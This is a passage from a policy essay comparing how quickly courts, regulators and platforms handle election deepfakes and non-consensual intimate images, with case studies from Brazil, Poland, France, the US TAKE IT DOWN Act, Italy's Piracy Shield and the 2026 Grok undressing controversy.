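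On 8 May 2026 the full TSE unanimously upheld a decision by Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva to restore the fine. Leitão had argued that the clip was an obvious joke with crude editing, and that regional courts required a deepfake to look believable. In the TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), Cueva answered that the ban is objective, so falsifying digital content for electoral purposes is enough to break it, without proof that the content could mislead a voter.

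This rule is attractive for a fast court because a judge can apply it without predicting how voters will react. It is also harsh, because it punishes a harmless joke the same way as a forged confession. Judges at three levels had time to consider the point, and the final opinion addresses Leitão's arguments one by one. But the ruling came 18 months after the election. Leitão had narrowly won and had been mayor for 16 months, so the fine was a very small penalty if the video had helped him at all.

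### What counts as a deepfake?

The unanimity lasted less than four months. On 25 July 2026 an AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro with a synthetic voice addressed his party's convention and endorsed his son for president. Bolsonaro could not appear himself because he was serving a 27-year sentence under house arrest for leading a coup attempt. Lula's party and two allies asked the TSE for an urgent order against the video.

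Within days, Nunes Marques, by then the TSE's president, and the Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes disagreed over the case (Correio Braziliense, *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE*, 2026). A month after the convention, Mendonça was still proposing a legal test (Ribeiro, *Brazil's electoral court is still arguing over what a deepfake actually is*, 2026). The court ruled on 1 September, 38 days after the broadcast.

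The court refused the order by four votes to three. Under its new definition, a deepfake must be realistic enough to simulate a genuine recording, and its purpose must be to create, reproduce or alter a person's image, voice or statements. The justices also voted five to two to limit the ban to electoral propaganda, according to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026). Savarese's *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) reported that the majority regarded the avatar's speech as part of a private event before the official candidacy. Streaming a convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement there into early campaigning.

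Three of the four justices in the majority had joined the Fortaleza ruling in May. The two decisions are formally compatible, because one concerns how a clip looks and the other concerns whether it could mislead anyone. But Leitão lost with an argument much like the one that won in September, and a crude clip of Tom Cruise endorsing a mayor might now escape the ban. The Chucky video would too, although both would still need a label. Jair Bolsonaro had appointed two of the four justices in the majority, Nunes Marques and Mendonça, to the Supreme Court, and Lula had appointed a third, Dias Toffoli.

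The answer could affect more than 50 other cases, including some about faked endorsements and invented opinion polls, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). By then the official campaign had been running for two weeks, and the first round was 33 days away. Taking longer gave the seven justices time to argue the question properly, but in the meantime judges had to decide removal requests without knowing what the central term meant. The new test is fairer to jokes than the old one, but whether something is "realistic enough" is a matter of degree, so a single judge under time pressure will find the test harder to apply consistently.

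### A record caseload, and the cases that wait

By 21 October, four days before the run-off, the TSE had registered 804 technology-related actions in the presidential race, compared with 325 in 2022 and 388 in 2018 (Meio News, *TSE bate recorde e contabiliza mais de 800 ações na reta final*, 2026). Electoral courts at all levels received more than 9,500 cases about disinformation and digital campaigning in the first round, up from 3,400 in the same period of 2022 (Spagnuolo, *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, 2026).

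AI is only part of the explanation, because campaigns also use the court to attack each other. After the election, Bahia Notícias' *Lula e Flávio acionaram TSE quase mil vezes durante a campanha eleitoral* (2026) reported 999 filings by the Lula and Bolsonaro campaigns, or about 14 a day over a roughly ten-week campaign.

These counts of filings do not show how many posts were removed, how many requests judges refused or how many orders were later reversed, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. Even a reversal rate would understate the number of mistakes, since few people will keep contesting a deleted video after the vote.

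Removing a post is also the mildest thing the TSE can do. If a campaign's lies or spending amount to abuse of power, the court can cancel the winner's mandate and bar the offender from running again. Such cases need witnesses, documents and sometimes bank records. The Elections Law sets one year as the longest reasonable duration for a case that could remove someone from elected office. Meio News reported that twelve investigations from the 2026 race were open in late October, and that lawyers close to the campaigns expected judgment nearer to the 2030 election.

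Earlier cases suggest that the TSE can decide major cases faster when it prioritizes them. On election day in 2018, Fernando Francischini, a candidate for the Paraná state assembly, falsely claimed in a live broadcast that voting machines were rigged. The TSE took away his seat in October 2021, when most of his term had passed. But it barred Jair Bolsonaro from office in June 2023, less than a year after he attacked the voting system at a meeting with foreign ambassadors.

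Fast removal limits the damage from a fake, but the delay before serious penalties weakens deterrence. A campaign that posts a fake in the last week before the vote can expect to lose the post within a day or so, perhaps pay a fine, and face any serious penalty years later.

### Poland's 24 hours

Poland gives its judges even less time than Brazil does. The laws also differ in what a claimant has to prove.

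| | Brazil | Poland | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Parties, coalitions, candidates, prosecutors | Candidates and election committees | Prosecutors, candidates, parties, anyone with an interest |
| First decision | 48 hours for the defence, then 24 for the judge | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Appeal | 24 hours to file, 24 to reply, 48 to rule | 24 hours to file, 24 to rule | 48 hours to rule |
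| What the claimant must show | A breach of the campaign rules | Untrue information in campaign material | A manifestly false claim, spread artificially and on a massive scale, that threatens the vote |

Under Article 111 of the Polish Electoral Code, a regional court can ban the material, order a correction or an apology, and make the speaker pay up to 100,000 zlotys to charity. It can rule even if a party who received proper notice is absent. In September 2018, a Warsaw appeal court overturned a lower court's ruling and ordered Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki to correct a false claim about the previous government's spending on roads.

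The 24-hour procedure can also punish legitimate criticism. *Kwiecień v. Poland* (2007) concerned an open letter urging the head of a district office to withdraw from the 1998 local elections. Polish courts, using an earlier version of the procedure, ordered the letter's author to apologise and pay. They treated everything in the letter as false statements of fact, without asking whether some of it was opinion. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the author's freedom of expression.

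*Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019) concerned a candidate in the 2006 local elections who had criticised local officials in a campaign booklet. The Polish courts quickly labelled his statements lies, stopped him from distributing the booklet and ordered a correction, an apology and a payment to charity. The Strasbourg court again found a violation, because the Polish judges had not properly considered whether he had a sufficient factual basis for what he wrote.

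The Strasbourg court accepted that states may want to correct false claims before a vote and that this requires a quick procedure, but it said the hurry must not strip defendants of their procedural protections. Haste also encourages the kind of mistakes made in these cases. Sorting a long text into facts and opinions, and checking the basis for each, takes more than a day, and it is quicker to call the whole text untrue. Correcting the errors took about eight years for the letter and nearly 13 for the booklet.

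The Polish procedure may work better for a deepfake than for a booklet, because whether a candidate spoke certain words is a single question of fact, with no opinion to separate from it. But 24 hours may not be enough to answer that question.

### France's narrow test

France tried to avoid wrongful orders by making all orders hard to obtain. A December 2018 law lets a Paris judge order any necessary and proportionate measure against online falsehoods in roughly the three months before a national or European election. The judge has 48 hours to rule.

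The claimant must show that the allegation is inaccurate or misleading and could distort the vote. The allegation must also have been spread deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means, such as bots or paid promotion. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, narrowed the test by requiring both the falsity and the risk to the vote to be manifest, and by excluding opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggeration.

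The first case failed in May 2019. On 1 May, Interior Minister Christophe Castaner tweeted that demonstrators had attacked a Paris hospital and assaulted its staff. Videos suggested they had only entered the grounds to escape the police, and two days later Castaner conceded that "attack" was the wrong word. Two Communist politicians, Marie-Pierre Vieu and Pierre Ouzoulias, asked the court to make Twitter remove the tweet before the European election.

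The judges refused the request on 17 May. They thought the tweet was exaggerated but not wholly invented, because people had entered the hospital grounds. There was no evidence that bots or paid promotion had spread it. The press had also challenged the minister's account widely enough for voters to make up their own minds.

The decision was sound, and the short deadline did little to weaken it, because the test let the judges dismiss a doubtful claim without settling every fact about the demonstration. The same test may be too narrow for deepfakes. If ordinary people share a cloned voice because they believe it, the spread may be massive without being artificial. A good clone is also not manifestly false until somebody has analysed it. The fake recording of Michal Šimečka in Slovakia might well have stayed online under the French law.

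The 48 hours also start only when the case reaches the judge. Castaner's tweet had been public for 16 days when the judge ruled, and most people who ever saw it probably did so in the first two days.

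## What do takedown deadlines achieve, and what do they remove by mistake?

The Polish and French deadlines bind judges, while other legislatures have set deadlines for platforms. Once somebody complains, the platform has a fixed number of hours to remove the material. In that time its staff or software must settle questions that would otherwise go to a court, such as whether the woman in a photograph agreed to its publication. A judge hears of the case only if one side sues later, and for most complaints nobody reviews the platform's decision.

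### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), signed by President Donald Trump in May of that year, covers intimate images published without the consent of the person they show, whether a camera or an AI tool produced them. It makes publishing such an image a federal crime, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. It also gives platforms a removal deadline, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced since 19 May 2026.

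Only the person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them, can make the request that starts the deadline. The request must be in writing and contain a signature, contact details and enough information to find the image. It must also include a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the publication was not consensual, with any facts that would help the platform decide. The Act does not require proof of identity or an oath.

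The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". Platforms usually look for copies with a hash, a short code computed from the file. In its guide for businesses, the FTC encourages them to share hashes so that other platforms can block the same picture. But a cropped or recoloured picture is no longer identical, and an AI tool can make fifty different fakes of one person in an afternoon. That person or their agent would have to report each fake.

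The duty covers most services built around users' posts, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC counts messaging services among them. Email and broadband providers are exempt. Sites that mainly publish their own material but allow comments are also exempt, unless they regularly publish intimate images without consent.

The removal duty is also wider than the crime. Publishing an intimate image of an adult is not a crime under the Act if the image is a matter of public concern, or if the person voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting. The removal part includes neither exception. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) likewise warns that the takedown system may cover more content. A newspaper's photograph of a naked protester could therefore be lawful to publish and still prompt a removal request that looks valid.

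The Act defines intimate images narrowly. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies AI-generated abuse imagery, points out in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that the definition does not cover bikini and lingerie pictures, but she expects victims to file takedown requests about them anyway.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require a platform to tell the person who posted an image about a removal request, hear their answer, offer an appeal or restore an image it removed by mistake, though the platform may do so voluntarily. The Act sets no penalty for a false request, and it protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) describes this protection as a safe harbour for material that reasonably appears to be a non-consensual intimate image. It may therefore not cover a platform that removes every reported image without reviewing it, though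 most platforms' terms of service let them delete what they like.

American copyright law, which has had a notice system since 1998, treats uploaders better than the Take It Down Act does. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform must restore the material 10 to 14 working days later unless the complainant sues. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice is liable for the damage. A request under the Take It Down Act has much the same effect as a court order made without telling the other side, but it never expires and no hearing follows.

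The Act gives a victim no right to sue a platform that doesn't answer her request. She can complain to the government once the 48 hours have passed, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises. The agency can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but a case against a platform will take far longer than 48 hours.

### The first months of enforcement

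In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent warning letters about the law to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and Discord. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore takedown requests or provide no way to submit them.

The FTC also warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools remove the clothes from people in photographs. The alleged violation was only that the companies seemed to have no process for requesting the removal of images. The FTC's standard letter added that it was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. A company could fix this by adding a request form and still let users make nude images of people.

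The Act's criminal provisions have produced more visible results. In June 2026 federal authorities seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. The sites had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes, including some of heads of state and members of royal families, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey). Two months earlier, James Strahler had pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from NCOSE, an anti-pornography group that campaigned for the Act, counts these as the first domain seizures and the first conviction under it. Neither the seizures nor the conviction depended on the 48-hour deadline, so they are not evidence that the deadline works.

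The best evidence would be the number of takedown requests, the share that platforms rejected, how long platforms took to respond and how many images they later restored. Pfefferkorn asked platforms to publish these figures by the end of 2026. Congress did not require any of them, so the public depends on what companies choose to release. The omission is strange in a law that leaves so many decisions to private companies, and it would have been easy to fix.

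### Who starts the clock elsewhere

Takedown deadlines that look alike can differ in who decides whether the material is illegal. Sometimes the platform has to decide, and sometimes a public authority has already decided and the platform only has to obey.

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who first decides that the material is unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, intimate images | 48 hours | Request from the person depicted or their agent | Platform |
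| Britain, intimate images (announced February 2026) | 48 hours | Report to the platform | Platform |
| Germany, NetzDG (until 2024) | 24 hours if obviously illegal, usually 7 days otherwise | Any complaint | Platform |
| European Union, terrorist content | 1 hour | Order from a national authority | The authority, which need not be a court |
| India, unlawful content | 3 hours | Court or government order | Court or official |

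The EU's one-hour deadline, in force since June 2022, is the shortest of the five. Each member state names an authority that can order a platform to remove terrorist material throughout the EU, and that authority may be a court, a police force or a ministry. Except in emergencies, a company is told how the procedure works 12 hours before it receives its first order. Both the platform and the uploader can challenge an order in court, and the platform must keep the removed material for six months in case a challenge succeeds. An hour is enough for a company with overnight staff to carry out an order, but hardly enough to question it.

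In June 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down the main parts of a law against online hate, including both of its takedown deadlines. The law gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal hate speech after a user's complaint, and one hour to remove terrorist material or child abuse images after an official order. The Council thought 24 hours was too short for a company to assess the law and the context, especially with a possible fine of €250,000 for each failure. It objected to the one-hour rule because a company could not get a judge's opinion before it had to obey. Two years later, the Council accepted the French law that put the EU's one-hour rule into effect. That law let a company or uploader get a court ruling within 72 hours.

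India cut its deadline from 36 hours to three in February 2026. The clock starts when the platform receives a government or court order, according to ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026), so a judge does not have to be involved. The government announced the change on 10 February, and it took effect on 20 February, according to Bar & Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2026), which left companies ten days to prepare. The amendments also shortened the deadlines for users' complaints, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The limit for complaints about intimate images and impersonation fell from 24 hours to two. The platform has to judge those complaints itself, and American law allows 48 hours for this.

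Britain's version resembles the American one. In February 2026 the government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would make platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ministers wanted victims to have to report an image only once, after which other platforms would block it too.

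Germany's Network Enforcement Act, usually called NetzDG, covered the widest range of speech, including insults, threats and incitement. It applied from 2018 until a new law replaced most of it in May 2024. Anyone could complain, and the platform made the first decision. But before the authorities could fine a company for leaving up an illegal post, they had to ask a court whether the post was illegal. Under the Take It Down Act, a court is involved only if the FTC sues. Amendments to NetzDG in 2021 gave the complainant and the uploader a right to have the platform reconsider its decision.

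### Why the penalties push towards removal

A platform that wrongly refuses a request risks a penalty, while one that wrongly removes a post loses almost nothing. Suppose the FTC would pursue only one wrongful refusal in a thousand, and would then win the full $53,088. Each wrongful refusal costs the platform about $53 on average. Suppose also that an ordinary post will earn it 10 cents. If p is the chance that the request is genuine, refusing makes financial sense only if

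p × $53 < (1 − p) × $0.10,

which means that p must be below about 0.2%. On these invented figures the platform would remove an image even if only one request in 400 were genuine.

Posner's formula has the same form, but a judge who uses it counts the harm to both the victim and the uploader. If wrongly leaving an image up did ten times as much harm as wrongly removing one, the judge would remove it whenever the probability that the request was valid exceeded 9%. The company's threshold is far lower because nearly all of the harm from wrongful removals falls on other people. The company would also lose money by checking requests, since a review that takes two dollars' worth of a reviewer's time can save it 10 cents at most.

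Pfefferkorn calls the likely result "remove first, ask questions never". She expects abusive takedown requests against sex workers and gay and transgender users, and notes that Trump has vowed to use the Act against unflattering speech about him.

The German experience suggests that the pressure is weaker than this arithmetic implies. Companies faced fines of up to €50 million under NetzDG, but they turned down most complaints in the first half of 2018. YouTube removed or blocked 58,297 of the 214,827 items reported to it (27%), Twitter acted on 11% of about 265,000 complaints, and Facebook acted on 21% of 1,704 reported posts. Many complaints were probably groundless, though, and the German authorities later fined Facebook €2 million for counting too few complaints because its form was so hard to find.

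One likely reason is that the German fines were aimed at companies whose complaint systems failed repeatedly, so a single wrong decision brought no fine. A penalty for each violation gives a company far more reason to worry about individual cases. The American Act softens this a little, because it punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply". A platform that examined a doubtful request and recorded why it refused might well escape a penalty, but no company will want to be the first to test this.

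### How much lawful material disappears

The largest careful study of faulty notices, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), concerns copyright. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield drew a random sample of about 1,800 removal requests from more than 108 million sent over six months, nearly all of them to Google's web search. They compared each request with the work it named and the page it targeted. In 4.2% of cases the targeted material plainly was not the copyrighted work, which would be about 4.5 million requests across the full set. About another 28% raised clear questions about validity, for example because the use might have been lawful or the request did not properly identify the material.

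Copyright companies sent most of those requests with automated tools, so they are a poor guide to the requests that frightened people will send about pictures of themselves. A smaller part of the study, on requests to Google Image Search, is a closer comparison because individuals and small businesses often wrote these by hand. About 70% of them were questionable. One sender accounted for more than half of the sample, but even without that person's requests, more than a third had problems. Google may have refused some of the faulty requests, so these figures don't show how many removals were wrongful.

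In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom tested whether internet providers would remove lawful material. It posted a text by the writer Multatuli, who died in 1887, with ten providers, then complained on behalf of an invented society that claimed to own the copyright. Seven of the ten took the text down, although the posted page made it obvious that it was out of copyright. Ten complaints are too few to give a reliable rate of wrongful removal, and the providers were mostly small. But it was easier for their staff to judge whether this text was in copyright than it would be to judge whether somebody consented to a photograph.

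The comments study that Truong and colleagues cite comes from the Future of Free Speech, a think tank. For *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), its researchers collected comments under popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels, later checked which had disappeared, and had lawyers assess whether those were lawful. The lawful share of the missing comments was highest in Germany, at 99.7% on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube. In France it was 92.1% and 87.5%.

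The researchers suggest that NetzDG may have contributed to the German figures. But in Sweden, which had no such law, 94.6% of the deleted comments on each platform were lawful. If the Swedish figure shows what would have happened in Germany without NetzDG, the deadline accounts for perhaps five percentage points of the German figures.

Even that may be too much, because almost any moderator will score badly on this measure when offences are rare. If 10 of 10,000 comments are illegal, a platform that catches all 10 and wrongly deletes 1% of the rest will delete about 110 comments, 91% of them lawful. The share of lawful comments deleted because of the law would be more useful, but the study was not designed to measure it.

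Appeals offer another way to count mistakes. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body, whose rulings do not bind the platform. The European Commission reported that these bodies dealt with more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, reported in 2025 that it had ruled against the platform in over three-quarters of about 1,500 decisions. But many of those were default rulings, made because the platform had not sent it the disputed post.

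In February 2026 the Commission added that platforms had reversed about 30% of some 165 million decisions challenged through their internal appeals in two years. These rates don't measure errors across all removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Most of the disputes also concern the platforms' own rules rather than a legal deadline, and some are complaints that a post stayed up. The figures do show that a second review often changes the decision, but the poster of a picture removed under the Take It Down Act has no right to one.

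### Thirty minutes to block a football match

Italy has the fastest system, and its mistakes are publicly visible. A pirated broadcast of a football match is worth little once the match is over, so a 2023 law gives internet providers 30 minutes to block it. Rights holders enter the addresses of suspected pirate streams into Piracy Shield, which automatically passes them to the providers. The communications regulator, AGCOM, has operated the platform since February 2024. No judge checks the addresses, and in practice nobody else outside the company that complained does either.

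On Saturday 19 October 2024, a rights holder entered an address that Google Drive uses to deliver files into Italy's blocking system. Italian providers blocked it as instructed, and people across the country could not download their own documents for several hours, in some cases until the next day. A web search would have shown that the address belonged to Google. Earlier that year, the system had blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, and cut off many lawful sites that shared it.

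Sommese and colleagues (2025) found in *90th Minute* that the blocks caught hundreds of legitimate websites, often without their owners' knowledge, while the pirates moved to new addresses. Speed only partly explains the damage to legitimate sites. Many unrelated websites can share a numerical internet address, so blocking it, unlike deleting a single post, can affect them all at any speed. The 30-minute deadline contributed by removing the time in which someone might have noticed the mistake.

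A list of addresses that nobody may block without a human check would prevent the most embarrassing errors with almost no delay. It would not help the owner of a small website, who will never be on such a list and may need days to work out why the site has lost its Italian customers.

### What platforms leave up

Without a deadline, platforms often do very little. Singapore's media regulator reported in 2025 that the large platforms had failed to act in time on more than half of legitimate user complaints, and that most took five days or more on average. The finding on missed complaints helped persuade the government to create an Online Safety Commission. If the removal rate is constant, as Truong and colleagues assume, an average delay of five days leaves 78% of harmful posts online after 30 hours.

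Whether X removes a nude image can depend on the legal claim the victim can make. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei and colleagues posted on X 50 AI-generated nude pictures of people who do not exist. They reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all the pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks.

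The test was small, with fifty pictures on one platform, and it took place before the Take It Down Act. But the pictures were of the same kind, so X was clearly able to remove them quickly, and it did so when a copyright claim might have cost it money. This is the best evidence that legal pressure works. A deepfake victim usually cannot claim copyright, however, because she did not make the picture.

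Victims describe the same neglect. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who had reported intimate images. They found that the reporting processes were hostile, opaque and ineffective, with forms that left no room for what had happened and responses that varied from one report to the next. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but they show how a complaint can fail before anyone has judged it.

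A deadline helps only after the victim has filed a valid request. Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act Is US Law* notes that some sites bury their policies in long legal documents or make victims open an account before they can report anything. A company could in theory meet every 48-hour deadline by making the form nearly impossible to find. The Act therefore requires clear and conspicuous notice of the process, and the FTC wants platforms to accept requests from people without accounts and to give each request a tracking number. These rules may matter more to victims than whether the limit is 48 hours or 24.

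### Are intimate images a special case?

Defenders of short deadlines can fairly reply that most of the evidence on overblocking concerns material other than intimate images. Whether a hateful comment is illegal may depend on its context, such as whether it is being quoted. For an intimate image, the platform has to check only whether the picture is intimate, whether it shows the person complaining, and whether she agreed to its publication. It does not have to determine whether the picture is a deepfake, the question that gives election judges the most trouble, because the Act covers both real and fake images.

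The first two checks are usually quick. Consent is harder to check because lawful pornography and a stolen recording can look exactly the same, and often only the person depicted can tell a platform which it is. Her signed statement is therefore real evidence, and for most personal images it is probably true. It is much weaker evidence for commercial material, where a performer may regret a contract, or a rival or hostile stranger may pose as her.

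The two mistakes also do unequal harm. If wrongly leaving the image online does 100 units of harm and wrongly removing it does 5, Posner's formula supports removal whenever the chance that the complaint is true exceeds about 5%. Five units may be too high for a snapshot posted by an angry former boyfriend, but it is far too low for a sex worker whose income comes from her pictures, or for a news site with proof that a senator sent the image to an intern.

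Supporters of deadlines can add that the present default favours the person who posted. The Applied Social Media Lab at Harvard reports that the dominant platforms generally keep a flagged image visible while they check the complaint, instead of hiding it first. If checking takes a week, the image stays up for that week and the victim bears all the harm from the delay.

Forty-eight hours is still too slow for a picture that spreads as fast as the Facebook posts of early 2021. The deadline also runs from the request, so a woman who discovers the picture after ten days may wait until day 12 for its removal. But an intimate image does much of its damage later. Pfefferkorn has found that victims fear every future search of their name by an employer, a college or a new partner. Removing the image on the second day prevents years of that fear, while almost nothing is gained by removing an election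 fake the day after the vote.

The argument for removing first is strong here, but removal need not be permanent. A platform could hide the picture at once and then ask the person who posted it for evidence of consent, such as a signed release. It should keep the picture hidden while it considers the answer. Copying the counter-notice from copyright law would be a mistake, because a former boyfriend could get the picture back online by signing a form and waiting two weeks if the woman in it could not afford to sue him.

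## How fast did courts and regulators act against Grok's undressing images?

Hiding a reported picture does not stop the tool that made it from making more. On or around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of X, his social network, could have the chatbot Grok edit any image posted there, and many told it to undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

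*Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) shows that authorities in ten countries and the European Commission had responded by the middle of January. Their speeds are unusually easy to compare because all of them faced the same tool in the same weeks. The table counts days from 29 December.

| Body | First action | First binding effect | Latest known position |
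|---|---|---|---|
| xAI and X | 4 January: more filters on images of children (day 6) | 9 January: image tool limited to paying users (day 11) | Told the Amsterdam court in March that its safeguards worked |
| India | 3 January: ministry's notice to X (day 5) | Same notice: X must fix Grok and report back | 8 January: ministry not fully satisfied with the reply |
| European Commission | 5 January: public condemnation (day 7) | 8 January: order to keep documents (day 10) | Investigation opened on 26 January, pending on 3 December |
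| Ofcom, Britain | 5 January: questions to X (day 7) | Formal demands for information, but no order to change Grok | Investigation opened on 12 January, still open on 14 October |
| Indonesia | 10 January: access blocked (day 12) | Same block | Summoned X for talks in January |
| Malaysia | Early January: statement of concern | 11 January: access restricted (day 13) | 13 January: announced legal action |
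| California | 14 January: investigation (day 16) | None known; cease-and-desist demand by 16 January (day 18) | Outcome unclear |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | February: investigation | None known | Outcome unclear |
| Amsterdam District Court | 19 February: application (day 52) | 26 March: order (day 87) | Unclear whether the companies appealed or complied |

### Blocks, letters and inquiries

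Indonesia and Malaysia were the only governments in the table that cut off access to Grok within the first two weeks. This was a blunt measure. It also stopped harmless uses, such as a student in Jakarta using the chatbot for homework, and a block inside Indonesia could not stop someone in another country from digitally undressing an Indonesian woman. Malaysia said its restriction would last until X had effective safeguards, so the company at least knew how to get it lifted.

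India's ministry acted a week earlier but left the tool running. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the ministry told X to remove unlawful content, punish the users responsible and review how Grok worked. The Commission's order of 8 January was only to preserve evidence. California's cease-and-desist letter was in effect a threat to sue, and such a letter carries no fine until a court agrees with it.

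X's own changes probably prevented more images than any authority did, and it is hard to know which authority, if any, prompted them. X limited the tool to paying users on 9 January, the day Ofcom's deadline for an explanation expired and the day before Indonesia's block. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Andrews notes in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* that this came shortly after California's attorney general opened his investigation. But by then two countries had also blocked Grok, and X was under formal investigation in Britain.

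These restrictions were incomplete. The changes reportedly covered public requests to the Grok account but not the separate Grok Assistant, and users in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). X also relied partly on blocking by the user's location. The Media Leader pointed out that a paying user in a country where such images are legal could therefore still make them of someone living where they are illegal.

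In January, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Ofcom's investigation "must not take months and months" (Crowell & Moring, *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*). On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) said its staff were working round the clock. Nine months later, the investigation was still open with no provisional finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed it to illegal content and promised another update before the end of the year.

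Ofcom's procedure explains part of the delay. Ofcom must set out provisional findings and let the company respond before it can impose a fine. In the worst cases, it can ask a court for an interim order requiring payment firms or advertisers to drop a service, or internet providers to block it. But it must first show that the company is probably breaking the law. In *Online Safety Act*, Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee that this takes nearly as much evidence as a full order. Griffiths suggested a new power to order interim action in urgent cases without going to court first, and so came close to admitting that Britain had no fast way to deal with Grok in January.

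Regulators in different countries could not pool their powers. Their online safety network coordinates but does not enforce, and national rules limit what its members may tell each other, according to Tech Policy Press' *Regulators are going after Grok and X*.

### Five weeks in Amsterdam

Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought the regulators were too slow (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). On 4 February it wrote to xAI, to the American company X Corp. and to X's Irish subsidiary, demanding that they stop the undressing and the child abuse imagery. None replied. On 19 February it applied for summary proceedings, and the same day the court set a hearing for 12 March. The Amsterdam District Court (2026) gave its judgment on 26 March, 35 days after the application.

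The companies used that time to file a written defence and exhibits, and three lawyers argued their case at the hearing. This made the procedure much safer than an order without notice, but also much slower.

The court dealt with standing in only a few paragraphs. Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect other people's interests. If it brings a public-interest claim without seeking damages, it need not name its supporters or show how many it has. The companies objected that Offlimits had not tried hard enough to negotiate first. The judge, E.A. Messer, pointed out that the companies had ignored Offlimits' letter until well after it had summoned them to court.

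The companies agreed that Grok should not undress people without consent or produce child abuse imagery. They said they had already fixed the problem by adding filters for images of children on 4 January and strengthening safeguards for real people on 20 January. The judge therefore had to decide a narrow question of fact, whether these measures worked.

### The test of 9 March

On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted either kind of image. At a meeting three days later, Offlimits told them that its own tests had produced such images but gave no details, so the lawyers wrote the same day to ask for the account, tool, prompts, dates and results.

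After the meeting, Offlimits tested Grok again. It uploaded a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing slowly. Grok made the video without checking whether he had agreed. Grok also produced images of an invented girl whom Offlimits described as about 14, one of them in a low-cut, semi-transparent top. Offlimits sent examples to the companies on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

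Messer thought the video cast reasonable doubt on the companies' denial, written "on the very same day". The judgment's account of the facts places that denial in the letter of 6 March, so the same-day date looks like a slip. The slip makes little difference, because the companies maintained the denial at the hearing, after seeing the video.

One video was enough because the companies had claimed that Grok never makes such images, and a single example disproves that. The video doesn't show how often Grok makes them. If the companies had claimed that their filters stopped 99% of attempts, Offlimits would have needed a much larger test.

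The companies answered that they had repeated the prompts and that Grok had refused. But they had tried them in the version of Grok built into X, and their safeguards apparently did not cover the standalone app. They also said that they had never tested prompts that included a child's age, because that is illegal. That is a fair reason not to run the test, but it means they cannot be certain how Grok would respond.

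Messer in effect required the companies to show that the safeguards worked, while Offlimits only had to give good reason to doubt it. This was sensible because the companies have the filters, logs and engineers, whereas the charity had a photograph and an account. Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the same doubt also made the case urgent enough for summary proceedings.

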